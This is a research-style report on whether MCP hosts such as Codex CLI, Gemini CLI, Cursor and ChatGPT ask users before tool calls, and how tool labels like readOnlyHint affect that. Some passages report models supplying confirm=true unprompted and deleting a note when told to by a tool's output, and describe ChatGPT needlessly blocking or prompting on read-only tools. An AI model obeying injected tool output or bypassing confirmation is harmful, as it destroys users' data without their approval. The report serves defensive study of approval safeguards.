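A false read-only label causes a different problem here than it does in approval. For example, a tool might add a line to a note by reading the whole note and writing it back with the new line at the end. Suppose its author has wrongly marked it read-only, and the model calls it twice in one turn, once to add milk to a shopping list and once to add eggs. If the calls overlap, both may read the old list, and whichever finishes second will overwrite the other's addition. The user wanted both calls and would have approved them, so asking first would not have prevented the loss, but running the calls in order would have.

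When a host uses the read-only label to decide whether to ask for approval, a single `delete_note` call mislabelled as read-only can do damage even if nothing else is running. Leaving the label off a search tool does little harm, since the user only gets an unnecessary approval prompt or the search runs after other calls instead of alongside them.

Even accurate labels don't make every pair of reads safe to run together. One lookup may depend on data that another loads into a cache, and several searches at once can exceed an outside service's rate limit. No MCP hint describes such dependencies or rate limits. The rule can also be too cautious, because it runs harmless repeated writes one at a time even if the author has marked the tool as safe to repeat.

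Vaughan hopes that faster execution will encourage more authors to label their tools, and reports that Claude Code uses the hint similarly. But speed gives authors a reason to set the label whether or not it is accurate. An author who marks a slow write tool as read-only to speed it up may also remove its approval prompt.

The same post claims that `readOnlyHint` only affects concurrency in Codex and doesn't bypass approval policies. This is partly right, because the hint can't override a user's `prompt` setting for a server. In `auto` mode, however, the approval code reads the hint directly, and the hint can cause a call to run without a prompt.

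Codex asks for approval before calling a tool with the contradictory labels read-only and destructive. But under the concurrency rule as Vaughan describes it, Codex could run several such calls at once after the user approved them.

### Gemini CLI, Goose and Cline

Most of the open-source hosts ignore hints by default and ask the user about either every MCP call or none. Gemini CLI asks about every call, while Cline and Goose (a general-purpose agent application) ask about none, according to Yao and colleagues. The table shows the default paths they found, including whether a server's own question (elicitation) can reach the user.

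| Host | `search_notes` | `add_note` | `send_note` | `delete_note` | No labels | Shows elicitation questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Runs | Runs | Asks | Asks | Asks | Yes |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks | No |
| Goose | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Yes |
| Cline | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | No |

By default, Gemini CLI asks the user before running a tool, whatever hints the server supplies. Hints affect that decision only if the user writes a policy rule that refers to them. Of the four hosts, Gemini CLI therefore most closely follows MCP's instruction to distrust hints. However, it also asks before every harmless search until the user saves an approval or writes a rule.

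Vaughan lists Gemini CLI among the agents whose default mode approves calls automatically based on hints, which conflicts with the study's reading of the code. The code is better evidence, because Vaughan's comparison relies on general product reviews. Qwen Code, which began as a copy of Gemini CLI, has replaced the approval prompt with a model reviewer.

By default, Goose runs tools without asking for approval, but users can choose a smart-approval mode. The study's finding that Goose ignores a destructive label applies only to the default. In smart-approval mode, `readOnlyHint` could still exempt a tool from approval. A tester could check by connecting two copies of `search_notes` in that mode, one with `readOnlyHint` and one without, and comparing the approval prompts.

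Goose and Cline differ in how they handle a server's own requests for confirmation. If `delete_note` sends an elicitation request asking whether to erase the note, Goose shows the user the question. Cline can't, so the server must either refuse or go ahead without confirmation. Yao and colleagues found a database server in MCP's official registry that goes ahead. Its tool for deleting an entire database asks for confirmation if the host supports elicitation. Otherwise, it deletes the database without asking, and Cline's default path wouldn't prompt the user either.

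Gemini CLI can't relay the server's question to the user, but its own prompt still gives the user a chance to stop the deletion. But if a stricter server allows `delete_note` to run only after its own question has been answered, the user can approve the call in Gemini CLI and it will still fail, because the server receives no record of that approval.

In February 2026, Codex offered elicitation only to apps connected through OpenAI's own service, but the version in the study also shows questions from other servers.

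The finding for Cline is the least certain of these results. Cline's own guide describes a "Use MCP servers" toggle, which implies that Cline asks the user when the toggle is off. Ctxo's advice to add its read-only tools to an approval list by hand implies the same. The guide and the study agree if the toggle is on by default in the version that the tracing agents read. If it is off by default, the agents probably missed an approval prompt.

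To check for such mistakes, Yao and colleagues had a second AI agent, from a different vendor, independently trace 20 of the hosts. It reached the same result for all 20. They also ran seven hosts, including Codex but not Gemini CLI, Goose or Cline, and found one difference from the code reading. The source code for opencode, another command-line agent, supported elicitation, but the release they ran did not. Code in a repository can be newer than the program people have installed, so a user with an older copy of Codex could have a version that runs unlabelled tools without asking.

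Each result also covers only an ordinary MCP call in a new interactive session, and a different mode can reverse it. Crush, a command-line agent, normally prompts but approves calls automatically when it runs without an interactive user. Codex refuses any call that needs approval in the same situation. Kilo Code, a coding agent for editors, has no approval step in its default code mode but does prompt in its plan and ask modes.

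## Surveys of many hosts

Two surveys cover enough programs to show how common approval steps are. Yao and colleagues traced 41 popular hosts and agent SDKs in detail. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) covered 1,723 applications in less detail. Both found an approval step in roughly a third of applications, but they defined it so differently that the agreement is mostly a coincidence.

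### What 41 hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues found no approval step on the default path in 32 of the 41 programs. The table sorts their list by type of program.

| Type | Asks before most MCP calls | Decides from hints | Model reviewer decides | No approval step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agents (6) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Code editors and extensions (5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chat, workflow and other applications (14) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
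| SDKs (16) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| All (41) | 7 | 1 | 1 | 32 |

Six of the 11 coding tools ask the user before ordinary MCP calls. Of the 14 other applications, only the chat program Jan does. The 13 that don't ask include LibreChat, Open WebUI, and the workflow platforms n8n and Dify. One likely reason for the difference is that coding agents needed an approval prompt for terminal commands anyway, and their developers could reuse it for MCP tools.

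*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that coding agents are more cautious. It rated the default settings of 40 coding agents and confirmed that 30 have a mode that skips some or all confirmations. In 26 of those, the user has to turn it on. Permission controls for MCP were active by default in 22 of the 29 agents that have them. But this category includes limits on which servers and tools an agent can use, so an agent could have active controls and still run `delete_note` without asking.

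Three of the hosts without an approval step have narrower checks that, by default, do not cover a call to `delete_note` on a server the user has added. LobeHub prompts the user only for blacklisted shell commands and paths to files that contain credentials. Cherry Studio prompts only for certain tools on a bundled file server that is off by default. Kilo Code prompts only in its plan and ask modes.

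The SDKs need separate treatment because developers build applications on top of them and can add an approval step. Of the 16 SDKs, seven have a dedicated approval option that is off by default, five have a general hook that can run code before a tool call, and four have neither. Counting the SDKs raises the share of programs with no approval step from 64% (16 of 25 applications) to 78%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone choosing a finished product.

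### How the tracing worked

The AI agents that traced the code read one fixed version of each program. For SDKs, they followed the simplest documented use. Yao and colleagues also noted where a program behaved differently without an interactive user, for its built-in tools, or for particular arguments.

In the second trace, another vendor's agent checked 20 of the programs and agreed with the first trace on all of them, so frequent random mistakes are unlikely. If those 20 were chosen at random, the disagreement rate across all the programs could still be as high as about 14%. Both agents could also have made the same error, such as overlooking the same setting. Live runs of seven hosts provided a further check.

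The choice of programs matters more than any tracing errors. Yao and colleagues chose them deliberately, favouring the projects with the most GitHub stars in each category. That is a sensible way to cover well-known programs, but it means the 64% figure can't be generalized from these 25 applications to all MCP applications. Each application also counts equally, however many people use it.

### A destructive label almost never adds a prompt

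In 39 of the 41 programs, setting `destructiveHint: true` changed nothing on the default path. Seven of these ask before ordinary MCP calls anyway, and the other 32 don't ask with or without the hint. The two exceptions are Codex CLI, whose approval rule uses the hint, and Qwen Code, where it might affect the model reviewer's decision.

Even in Codex, adding `destructiveHint: true` to an unlabelled `delete_note` tool doesn't cause an extra prompt, because the version in the study already asks the user about tools with no labels.

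Carefully labelling dangerous tools gains almost nothing on these default paths. Labels that mark a tool as safe have more effect, since they can remove a prompt in both Codex and VS Code. The finding doesn't extend to ChatGPT or Claude, which were not among the 41 hosts and whose makers document some role for hints.

### Pairing tools with hosts

Even if a host has no approval step, the server might ask the user before deleting a note. Yao and colleagues therefore combined their host results with a sample of real tools.

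The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random from the rest. A program searched the code for tools that might be destructive, using signs such as a name containing "delete" or a `destructiveHint: true` label. Two language models from different vendors then examined 366 of the flagged tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive, meaning that a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands.

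Two people independently labelled 60 of the tools. They agreed with the models about how 58 of the tools handle confirmation, and about whether a tool was destructive in 51 of the 56 cases where they felt sure. In the other five cases, the models had called a tool destructive but the people considered its action reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. Correcting for this would remove about 12% of the tools labelled destructive.

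Yao and colleagues then paired every destructive tool with every host and worked out whether a person would have to approve the call. The table applies their method to four versions of `delete_note`.

| What the server does | Gemini CLI | Goose | Cline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | Host asks | Runs unapproved | Runs unapproved |
| Asks through the host, but runs if it can't | Host asks | Server asks | Runs unapproved |
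| Asks through the host, and refuses if it can't | Host asks | Server asks | Server refuses |
| Asks through its own web page | Host asks | Server asks | Server asks |

If the server only requires an argument such as `confirm=true`, the tool belongs in the top row, because the model can supply the argument without asking anyone. Pairs with Qwen Code go in a separate category unless the server asks the user or refuses the call, because Qwen Code's model reviewer may or may not stop it.

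The results are weighted because each randomly drawn repository represents about 22 in the registry, while each of the 200 most-starred repositories represents only itself. A tool from a randomly drawn repository therefore counts about 22 times as much as a similar tool from one of the top 200.

For the 25 applications, 60.7% of pairs have no enforced approval. The server asks through the host in 2.0%, asks by some other route in 0.9%, and refuses in 0.4%. Together these account for almost exactly the share of applications with no approval step:

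```
60.7 + 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 64.0%
16 applications / 25   = 64.0%
```

A few pairs on Codex, VS Code and Qwen Code also depend on the server, but they change the total by only a fraction of a percentage point. The 60.7% therefore mainly reflects the number of applications without an approval step, reduced slightly because some servers intervene. Each of those 16 applications contributes about 3.8 percentage points, so replacing one with an application that always asks would have lowered the result to about 57%.

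The pairing shows that servers seldom ask for confirmation when the host doesn't. Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Across all 41 programs, including the SDKs, 74.9% of pairs have no enforced approval.

### Seven closed-source applications

Many widely used hosts don't publish their source code. Yao and colleagues added seven of these using documentation alone: Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop. Including them lowered the share of application pairs without enforced approval from 60.7% to 47.5%.

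Almost all of that drop comes from the larger denominator. If the seven new applications contributed no unapproved pairs, the share would be 60.7% × 25/32, or 47.4%. Yao and colleagues therefore counted practically every call in all seven as subject to approval, based on the documentation.

That may be accurate, but the evidence is weaker than a trace of the code. Cline's guide implies a prompt that didn't appear in the trace. If Cline had been closed-source, it might well have counted as a host that asks the user.

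Zhu and colleagues also found closed products hard to assess. They rated each of the 40 coding agents on ten security mechanisms, with three language models and two researchers judging the evidence independently. For closed-source agents, 53.1% of the ratings were "unknown", compared with 15.9% for open-source ones. Cursor, Junie, Kiro and Devin are among the closed products in both studies.

### What if every host asked unless a tool is labelled safe?

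Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every host asked the user before calling any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. Under this rule, hosts would ask before calling `delete_note` whether its author had labelled it correctly or left out the labels, which is consistent with MCP's defaults. They would run a fully labelled `search_notes` or `add_note` without asking.

The table compares this rule with two other changes they considered. All figures are percentages of the pairs formed by matching tools with the 25 applications. The "harmless" column covers tools that the search program flagged but the language models judged not destructive.

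| Change | Destructive, runs unapproved | Destructive, server refuses | Harmless, user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 0.7 | 32.5 |
| Every host can relay a server's question | 56.7 | 0.0 | 35.2 |
| Every host asks unless the tool is labelled safe | 5.4 | 0.7 | 82.6 |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless a person has answered the server | 0.0 | 71.0 | 32.5 |

The refusals in the top row total 0.7%, compared with the 0.4% given earlier, because they include calls that a host had asked the user about before the server refused them.

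Having every host relay servers' questions to the user would help little, because few destructive tools send any. If every destructive tool required an answer before running, there would be no unapproved calls, but most of these tools would stop working on most hosts, sometimes even after the user had approved the call in the host.

If applications asked the user unless a tool was labelled safe, unapproved destructive pairs would fall by about nine-tenths, but the share of harmless pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. This implies that only about one in six of the harmless tools has a label that would exempt it.

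These percentages don't predict how many prompts a person would see in a day, because they count pairs, not calls. The harmless group also leaves out most tools that read data, because the search program doesn't normally flag a tool whose name starts with a word such as "get" or "list". Agents often call these tools many times in one task, so their labels have a large effect on the total number of prompts.

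Many of those tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random and could start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had hints on none, and one had no tools. A user who connected one of those 122 servers to a host with the proposed rule would see a prompt for every call, including searches.

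Servers that run remotely may cause fewer prompts. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, recorded the hints on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry. At least 52.8% of the tools were marked read-only and would run without a prompt under the rule. Without one large publisher, the figure is 26.0%. Both figures are minimums because they count only read-only tools that also have a value for `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning on a read-only tool. Many tool authors set it anyway, which suggests that some labels come from templates. A label's presence is therefore weak evidence that someone considered what the tool does.

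### Why 5.4% would remain

Under the proposed rule, a destructive tool can still run without approval if its author has labelled it read-only or non-destructive and its server doesn't get an answer from a person. The host's default no longer matters, so the remaining share is 5.4% for both the 25 applications and all 41 programs.

Some of those labels may be correct by MCP's definition. Yao and colleagues count sending a message as destructive, but an honest tool author could give `send_note` the label `destructiveHint: false`, and the host would run it without asking. Codex CLI's rule handles this case better because it also checks `openWorldHint`. Other labels may be correct because the language models classified too many actions as destructive, as they did with renaming a project.

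Hosts could catch more of these tools by skipping the prompt only for those marked read-only. That would bring back the prompt for `send_note`, but also for every use of `add_note`. A tool falsely marked read-only would still run without a prompt.

The true remainder is probably larger than 5.4%, because the search program failed to flag most destructive tools. Yao and colleagues checked this by having the language models list every tool in 40 of the repositories. The models found 319 destructive tools. The program had flagged 54 of these, found 134 without recognising them as possibly destructive, and missed the other 131.

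The tools that the search program misses are more likely to have labels that would exempt them from the proposed rule. For example, a tool called `tidy_notes` might erase old notes but have the label `destructiveHint: false`. The program would miss it because neither its name nor its label suggests deletion, and the rule would let it run because of that label. The program would easily find a tool called `delete_note` with a destructive label, which the rule would stop.

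Including the missed tools raises the unapproved share to at least 10.6% across all 41 programs. This is a minimum because Yao and colleagues assumed that the tools the program missed entirely have no labels, so every host would ask about them. If any of them have a safe label, the share is higher.

Even at 10.6%, the rule would be a large improvement on current defaults, which leave 77.3% of pairs unapproved once the missed tools are included. But the calculation assumes tool authors keep labelling their tools as they do now. If every host adopted the rule, authors would have a strong reason to mark tools as safe so that their users see fewer prompts, and some would probably do so carelessly.

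### Approval steps in 1,723 applications

Majeed and colleagues studied how applications use MCP servers, and approval was one of several features they examined. They searched GitHub with 46 queries and kept repositories with at least 10 stars, which left 6,994 candidates. Many of these were servers, SDKs or collections of documentation, so they used GPT-5 to pick out the applications. After a few removals, 1,723 remained.

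The researchers tested this step on 68 repositories that two of them had classified by hand. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 65. It missed two of the 21 applications but didn't label anything else as an application. In a later check of 30 repositories it had labeled as applications, 29 of the labels were correct.

The researchers then used a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, to check each application for three kinds of control: an approval step before a tool call, a list or switch that enables and disables servers or tools, and a log of tool activity. The model was given the project's introductory file and up to 20 source files with relevant keywords. It could answer "unsure", and the researchers resolved most of these cases by hand.

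The results for the two controls that can stop a call were:

| Control | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step that blocks the call until the user answers | 638 of 1,714 | 37.2% |
| List or switch to enable and disable servers or tools | 1,325 of 1,717 | 77.2% |
| Neither | About 340 of 1,703 | 20.0% |

The totals differ because the researchers left out applications whose labels they couldn't resolve. The most common combination, found in 40.0% of applications, was logging and an enable/disable list with no approval step. In such an application, a user can switch off `delete_note` in advance, but if it's on, the model can call it at any time, and the log would only record the deletion.

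Excluding "unsure" answers, GPT-5 mini agreed with the researchers' labels 98.3% of the time on 50 applications. That test was somewhat easy, because the researchers had used the same 50 applications to define the categories and 10 of them to choose the model. On a new random sample of 30, agreement was 96.5% overall and at least 93.1% on every question. Errors of that size could move the 37.2% figure by a few points, but it would stay below half.

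The model is probably more likely to miss an approval step than to report one that doesn't exist. Its instructions required clear evidence in the code, and it read files that mention MCP before it read other files. If an application puts its general permission dialog in a file that never mentions MCP, the evidence might not include that dialog.

An approval step may make little sense for some of the 1,723 applications. About 21.6% are tools for building, testing or debugging AI and MCP systems, and 9.7% are infrastructure such as proxies that pass calls between other programs. Asking for approval would add nothing in a debugging tool where a developer starts each call by hand.

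### Why the two surveys' rates differ

Of the 25 applications that Yao and colleagues traced, eight (32%) have an approval step based on fixed rules turned on by default. If Qwen Code's model reviewer, which is also on by default, counts as an approval step, the total is nine (36%). Majeed and colleagues reported a similar figure, 37.2%, but they counted any approval step in the code, whether or not it is on by default.

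Majeed and colleagues cite the chat application 5ire as an application with an approval step, because it can ask before a tool call and offers the choices "always", "never" and "once". Yao and colleagues list it as having no approval step by default. The two findings can both be right if approval is off until a user turns it on. 5ire's *Changelog* describes the feature as something users "can now set", which is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't state the default. The two teams may also have looked at different versions of 5ire.

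Yao and colleagues would have counted at least 12 of 25 applications (48%) if they had counted approval steps as Majeed and colleagues did. Eight applications have a rule-based step by default. The other four are 5ire, which has approval rules; Goose, which has a smart-approval mode; Kilo Code, which asks in some of its other modes; and Cline, whose guide describes a setting for automatic approval. Majeed and colleagues' figure of 37.2% would have been lower if they had left out applications whose approval step is off by default, but they didn't record how many there were.

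The gap between offering an approval step and using it by default is widest among the SDKs. Twelve of the 16 let developers add an approval step before a tool call, but none asks for approval unless a developer sets it up. Majeed and colleagues excluded SDKs from their survey, but an application built on one would count as having an approval step only if its developer had added it.

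## Live tests and user reports

A running host can behave differently from its documentation or source code because of a bug, an old release or a setting that the vendor changes remotely. Yao and colleagues ran seven of the hosts whose code they had traced, and six behaved as expected. Users' reports cover more products and settings, but often don't make clear what caused a fault.

### Seven hosts and a tool that deletes notes

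Yao and colleagues built a small test server whose `delete_note` tool removes an entry from a list in memory. They left each host's approval settings at their defaults, asked it to delete a note titled "old draft", and read the outcome from the server's log.

The test server had three versions. The first only labelled the tool as destructive. The second asked the user through elicitation and refused if the host couldn't relay the question. The third required the argument `confirm=true`. The table shows which hosts ran the tool without showing their own approval prompt.

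| Host | Destructive label only | Server asks the user | Server requires `confirm=true` |
|---|---|---|---|
| opencode 1.19.5 | Deletes the note | Server refuses | Model supplies the argument |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0, LangChain's MCP adapters 0.3.2, mcp-use 1.7.1 | Delete the note | Server refuses | Model supplies the argument |
| fast-agent 0.10.48 | Deletes the note | User sees the question | Model supplies the argument |
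| Codex CLI without an interactive user | Host refuses | Host refuses | Host refuses |

Crush and Codex CLI, in interactive use, showed an approval dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling it stopped the call.

In a larger set of runs on the four SDKs, one model included `confirm=true` in its first deletion call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it. When a tool's output contained an instruction to delete a second note, four of five inexpensive models deleted it about half the time.

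The live tests matched the source code except that opencode release 1.19.5 did not support elicitation, although the code in the repository does. Someone using that release would be unable to delete a note on a server that requires an answer from the user first.

These runs are good evidence of whether each host asks before a deletion, but weaker evidence of whether hints affect that decision, because they didn't include an otherwise identical tool labeled safe. Crush asks before almost every call and Codex asks because of the labels, but the two behave the same when tested with a single destructive tool.

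### Read-only tools that ChatGPT asked about

The most common complaint in these user reports is that applications ask the user too often. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's rule for when to ask during the period the ChatGPT reports cover, so their dates matter.

The fix Taylor found dates from 10 September 2025. His screenshots from before and after he added the hints are about 15 minutes apart, so the hints almost certainly caused ChatGPT to reclassify his tools from write to read.

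Some months later, correct labels no longer worked for some users. In the thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, which dates from between November 2025 and February 2026, the first poster had set `readOnlyHint: true` and had also tried setting `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` to `false`. ChatGPT still showed a "write" badge and asked before every call. A second developer reported the same behaviour, as did a ChatGPT Business customer in *Feature Request*, a thread that asks for a way to approve a connector permanently.

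In *Custom Internal App (MCP Server) Started Requesting Permission to Run All (read-only)*, from about February 2026, a developer wrote that a client's tools had run without prompts for a long time and then began to trigger them "haphazardly". Another user had solved a similar problem by setting `destructiveHint: false`, then deleting the server from ChatGPT and adding it again. The developers in the other thread had already tried that label without success, so adding the server again may have fixed the problem, possibly because ChatGPT had been using an old copy of the tool list.

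In the thread *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a developer reported that ChatGPT asked about every call to an app that had only read-only tools. A respondent who seems to work for OpenAI later explained, apparently after late May 2026, that read-only "isn't an automatic exemption". A model decides whether to ask based on the whole conversation, because a read can also leak data. For example, a call to `search_notes` sends the search text to the notes server, and that text might contain something private that the user mentioned earlier. The respondent added that the team was tuning the model but wanted it to be cautious.

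If that reply is accurate, the later prompts were intentional and the documentation was out of date. In its developer-mode guide, still published in June, OpenAI promised to respect `readOnlyHint`. But caution in the model doesn't explain why ChatGPT showed a "write" badge on read-only tools in the winter, since it could have prompted the user and still classified the tool correctly. The winter reports therefore seem to show more prompting than the rule at the time called for.

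OpenAI didn't announce a fix for the wrong badges in these threads. People who see too many prompts can adjust the permission levels for apps, which date from June 2026 according to OpenAI (2026), but these settings don't show whether ChatGPT now reads every label correctly.

### When the server is at fault

A host that follows its own rule can still ask the user to approve a harmless tool if the server has mislabeled it. GitHub found this problem in its own MCP server. The server is written in the programming language Go, where an unset true-or-false field looks the same as one set to false. A search tool whose author forgot to set `readOnlyHint` therefore appeared to be a write tool, and agents asked users to approve safe reads.

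*OSS release prep* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) describes the remedy, which GitHub merged on 29 May 2026. An automated check reads the source code and fails the build if any tool lacks an explicit value for `readOnlyHint`. All 97 tools passed, and the check caught the gap when its author removed the hint from one. The check forces each tool's author to choose a value but can't verify that the value is correct.

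GitHub's account also indicates that at least one agent skips the prompt for tools marked read-only. GitHub doesn't name the agents, but its own Copilot runtime is the most likely candidate. If it is Copilot, Microsoft's warning that server authors can't rely on `readOnlyHint` would mean that the label often prevents the prompt in Copilot sessions but isn't guaranteed to.

Developers can also blame a host for their own errors. In *MCP submission still blocked* (2026), a developer complained that OpenAI's submission form rejected tools that had all three required hints. The developer then posted a change to how the code passed the hints, with the comment "Fixed now". The response to `tools/list` shows what the host received, so it is a good first check when investigating similar complaints.

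### Cursor's saved approvals

Most of the Cursor reports concern saved approvals and automatic modes and don't involve hints. In an early example, *MCP commands not run automatically in YOLO mode*, users reported that version 0.46.11, from March 2025, prompted them before MCP calls even though they had turned on a mode that was supposed to run everything.

In *Allowlist not allowlisting*, a user of Cursor 2.4.35, from February 2026, clicked the button that adds a tool to the allowlist. Cursor ran that call but asked again the next time. A Cursor staff member called this a known issue. In *For every request to MCP Cursor asks me to confirm run*, Eugen described the same fault in a pre-release of version 2.7.0 and received a similar answer. These are clear cases of over-prompting, because Cursor had offered to remember the user's approval and its staff accepted that this should have worked.

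One possible cause is that Cursor saves approvals by name, and the name can change. The staff member wrote in the February thread that some users had seen the same server called `servername` in one session and `project-0-servername` in another. An approval under one name wouldn't match a call under the other. They suggested using a wildcard such as `*servername:*`. For the notes server that would be `*notes:*`, which would also approve every tool on a server called `team-notes`.

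Other suggested fixes remove far more protection than necessary. Staff advised both users to switch to modes that skip the allowlist prompt for MCP tools, and Eugen chose "Run Everything". A user who switches to stop needless prompts for `search_notes` also loses the prompt for `delete_note`.

In a reply to *Even with “Run Everything (Unsandboxed)” and “Legacy Terminal Tool” enabled, chrome-devtools MCP*, Cursor's staff acknowledged that Cursor could still ask about MCP tools in that mode. They pointed the user to another user's script, which resets stuck values in Cursor's database.

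The most careful report is Hitchcock's *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, which covers the 11 August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent. He noticed that approving a call rewrites the configuration file even if the approval is already there. When he repeated a call he had already approved, the file's modification time advanced by about three minutes but its contents did not change. Cursor must therefore have prompted him again and saved the same approval again.

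He also restarted the program and checked that his saved approvals were still in the file. The prompts were real, but he was wrong about their cause. His organisation's settings overrode his own, and Cursor was following its rule. A user's report can be good evidence that a prompt appeared without showing which rule caused it.

### Calls that ran without approval

Reports of under-prompting are much rarer. The clearest one for Cursor is *MCP Tool is called even if "skip" is clicked in confirmation dialog*, which gives these steps:

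1. Choose "Auto-Run in Sandbox" and add an MCP tool to the allowlist.
2. Ask for something that uses the tool. Cursor runs it without a prompt, as it should.
3. Switch to "Ask every time" and ask again.
4. Click "Skip" in the dialog that appears.

According to the report, Cursor runs the tool even though the user has changed the mode and refused the call, apparently because the old approval still takes effect. This is worse than a missing prompt, because the user has good reason to believe the tool did not run. If the tool were `delete_note`, the user might not find out until they looked for the note.

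The report is one person's account, but Cursor's staff appear to know of similar behavior. When Eugen complained about repeated prompts, they asked whether the tool waited for his answer or ran in the background while the dialog was still open. They would have had little reason to ask if every dialog made the tool wait.

Anthropic disclosed a different case in its release notes for the Claude app. In May 2026, it fixed a fault in some centrally managed installations, where administrators' policies for individual MCP tools didn't apply in every type of session. Even if an administrator had required approval for `delete_note`, Claude could have followed a different setting for some users. Anthropic didn't specify in the note which sessions were affected or whether any tool ran that shouldn't have.

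### Calls that the host refused without asking

A host can also block a call without asking the user to approve it. Users often mistake this for a broken server, because the model may report only that the tool failed.

*Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP* (2026) describes a mapping app whose developer had correctly labelled its `delete_zone` tool as destructive and closed-world. On the web, ChatGPT asked for confirmation, and the server's log recorded the call and a successful deletion. On two Android phones running version 1.2026.125 of the ChatGPT app, no prompt appeared and the server received nothing. In one test of another tool, ChatGPT's reply attributed the failure to OpenAI's safety controls.

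The developer then tried a harmless tool with similar labels, and it failed on Android too. But Dropbox's ChatGPT app showed a confirmation dialog on the same phone, so the Android app could display one. Since the same tool with the same labels led to a prompt on the web and a refusal on Android, the hints can't explain the difference.

In *Write actions blocked on custom MCP server*, from June 2026 or earlier, a ChatGPT Business customer reported that read tools worked but no write call reached the server. The same server worked in Claude and Copilot. A respondent on OpenAI's forum pointed to the published rule that ChatGPT may block especially risky actions. The rule doesn't show that the customer's calls were risky, and the customer reported that every write tool failed.

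The rule is less consistent with a series of refusals in summer 2026. *ChatGPT App MCP tool calls blocked by OpenAI safety checks* first describes a flight search labelled read-only, non-destructive and closed-world, which ChatGPT blocked before the server received a request. Other developers soon reported the same refusal message for tools that had worked for months.

One tester tried a tool that reads files. ChatGPT blocked a request for a particular file, later allowed the identical request twice, and then blocked it again. In a later test, the same request succeeded every time. The hints, the tool's name and its arguments had not changed, so a fixed rule based on them could not have produced these different results. A model reviewing the requests could have, and so could a fault in the service around the model. OpenAI replied that it was aware of the problem and was working "to tune things".

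A user in that thread recommended labeling every tool as non-destructive, which had seemed to reduce the refusals. If that works, it gives developers an incentive to label tools falsely. Another ChatGPT fault created the same incentive. For a time, the buttons for confirming or refusing a call disappeared, so calls that needed approval hung. In *Apps SDK Confirm action button disappeared / stopped showing*, a developer suggested setting `readOnlyHint: true`, which would skip the dialog. That label was accurate for the developer's example, a tool that only listed recipes, but others asked whether the setting also worked for tools that write. Users later reported that the buttons had returned.

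Cursor 2.4.21, from January 2026, had a similar fault. According to *Waiting on approval to run a mcp command but no button*, it waited for approval to run a browser tool but showed no button to approve it.

Developers can use a server's log to tell refusals from ordinary connection failures. In *Platform Chat + MCP Server + Never require approval = all tools calls fail*, stevenha found that calls from OpenAI's developer platform failed when he turned approval off and worked when he turned it on. According to his log, the requests reached the server and received a "not found" error after the connection had been closed, so the approval setting apparently triggered a technical fault rather than a safety refusal.

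### What complaints leave out

User reports can't show how common a fault is or which hosts are more reliable. ChatGPT and Cursor have forums where people post such problems, so finding fewer detailed cases for Claude, VS Code or Copilot doesn't mean those products work better.

Complaints are also biased towards faults that annoy people. Users notice when they have to approve the same search 30 times, but if the host runs `add_note` without the promised prompt, they see the task finish and may be pleased. Even an unwanted deletion may go unnoticed for weeks, and by then the user is unlikely to connect it with a missing prompt. The small number of under-prompting reports is therefore poor evidence that under-prompting is rare. Finding it requires making calls that should trigger a prompt and checking whether they do.

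### A test with the four notes tools

A reader can run such a test with a small server like the one Yao and colleagues built. The server should keep a few invented notes in memory and log the time of every call. `send_note` should write to the log instead of sending an email.

The test needs three versions of the labels, and everything else about the tools should stay the same:

- Full labels, as in the table for the notes server at the start of this report.
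- No labels.
- False labels, with `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false` on every tool.

To run a live test, the tester starts from a fresh profile with no saved approvals and records the host's version, mode and plan. The tester then asks the model to call each tool by name, in a new conversation each time, and chooses "allow once" if a prompt appears. After changing the labels, the tester removes the server and adds it again, in case the host has kept the old tool list.

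Here are the prompts to expect under the rules described in earlier sections:

| Rule | Full labels | No labels | False labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks (Gemini CLI) | All four | All four | All four |
| Never asks (Goose) | None | None | None |
| Asks unless read-only (VS Code's Local sessions, ChatGPT's 2025 rule) | Add, send, delete | All four | None |
| Codex CLI, version in the study | Send, delete | All four | None |
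| Codex CLI, code from February 2026 | Send, delete | None | None |

Each rule gives a different row, so twelve calls are enough to tell them apart if the host follows one of them. The server's log is needed to interpret each call:

| Prompt | Log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Appears | Call arrives after approval | The host asked and waited |
| Appears | Call arrives before an answer, or after a refusal | The prompt didn't hold the call |
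| None | Call arrives | The host ran it without asking the user |
| None | No call arrives | The host refused, the connection failed, or the model never tried |

To check the second row, refuse at least one `delete_note` call and see whether the note survives.

When a model decides whether to ask the user, a single attempt is weak evidence of how the host behaves. If a host asks half the time, there is a one in eight chance that it shows no prompt in three attempts, and about a one in a thousand chance that it shows none in ten. Tests of ChatGPT's current default therefore need to repeat the same request with the same tool.

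`openWorldHint` needs a separate test because, as Model Context Protocol contributors point out, it also concerns what a tool's output might contain. A tester can set it to `true` on `search_notes`, run a search, and see whether the host asks the user to review the result before the model continues.

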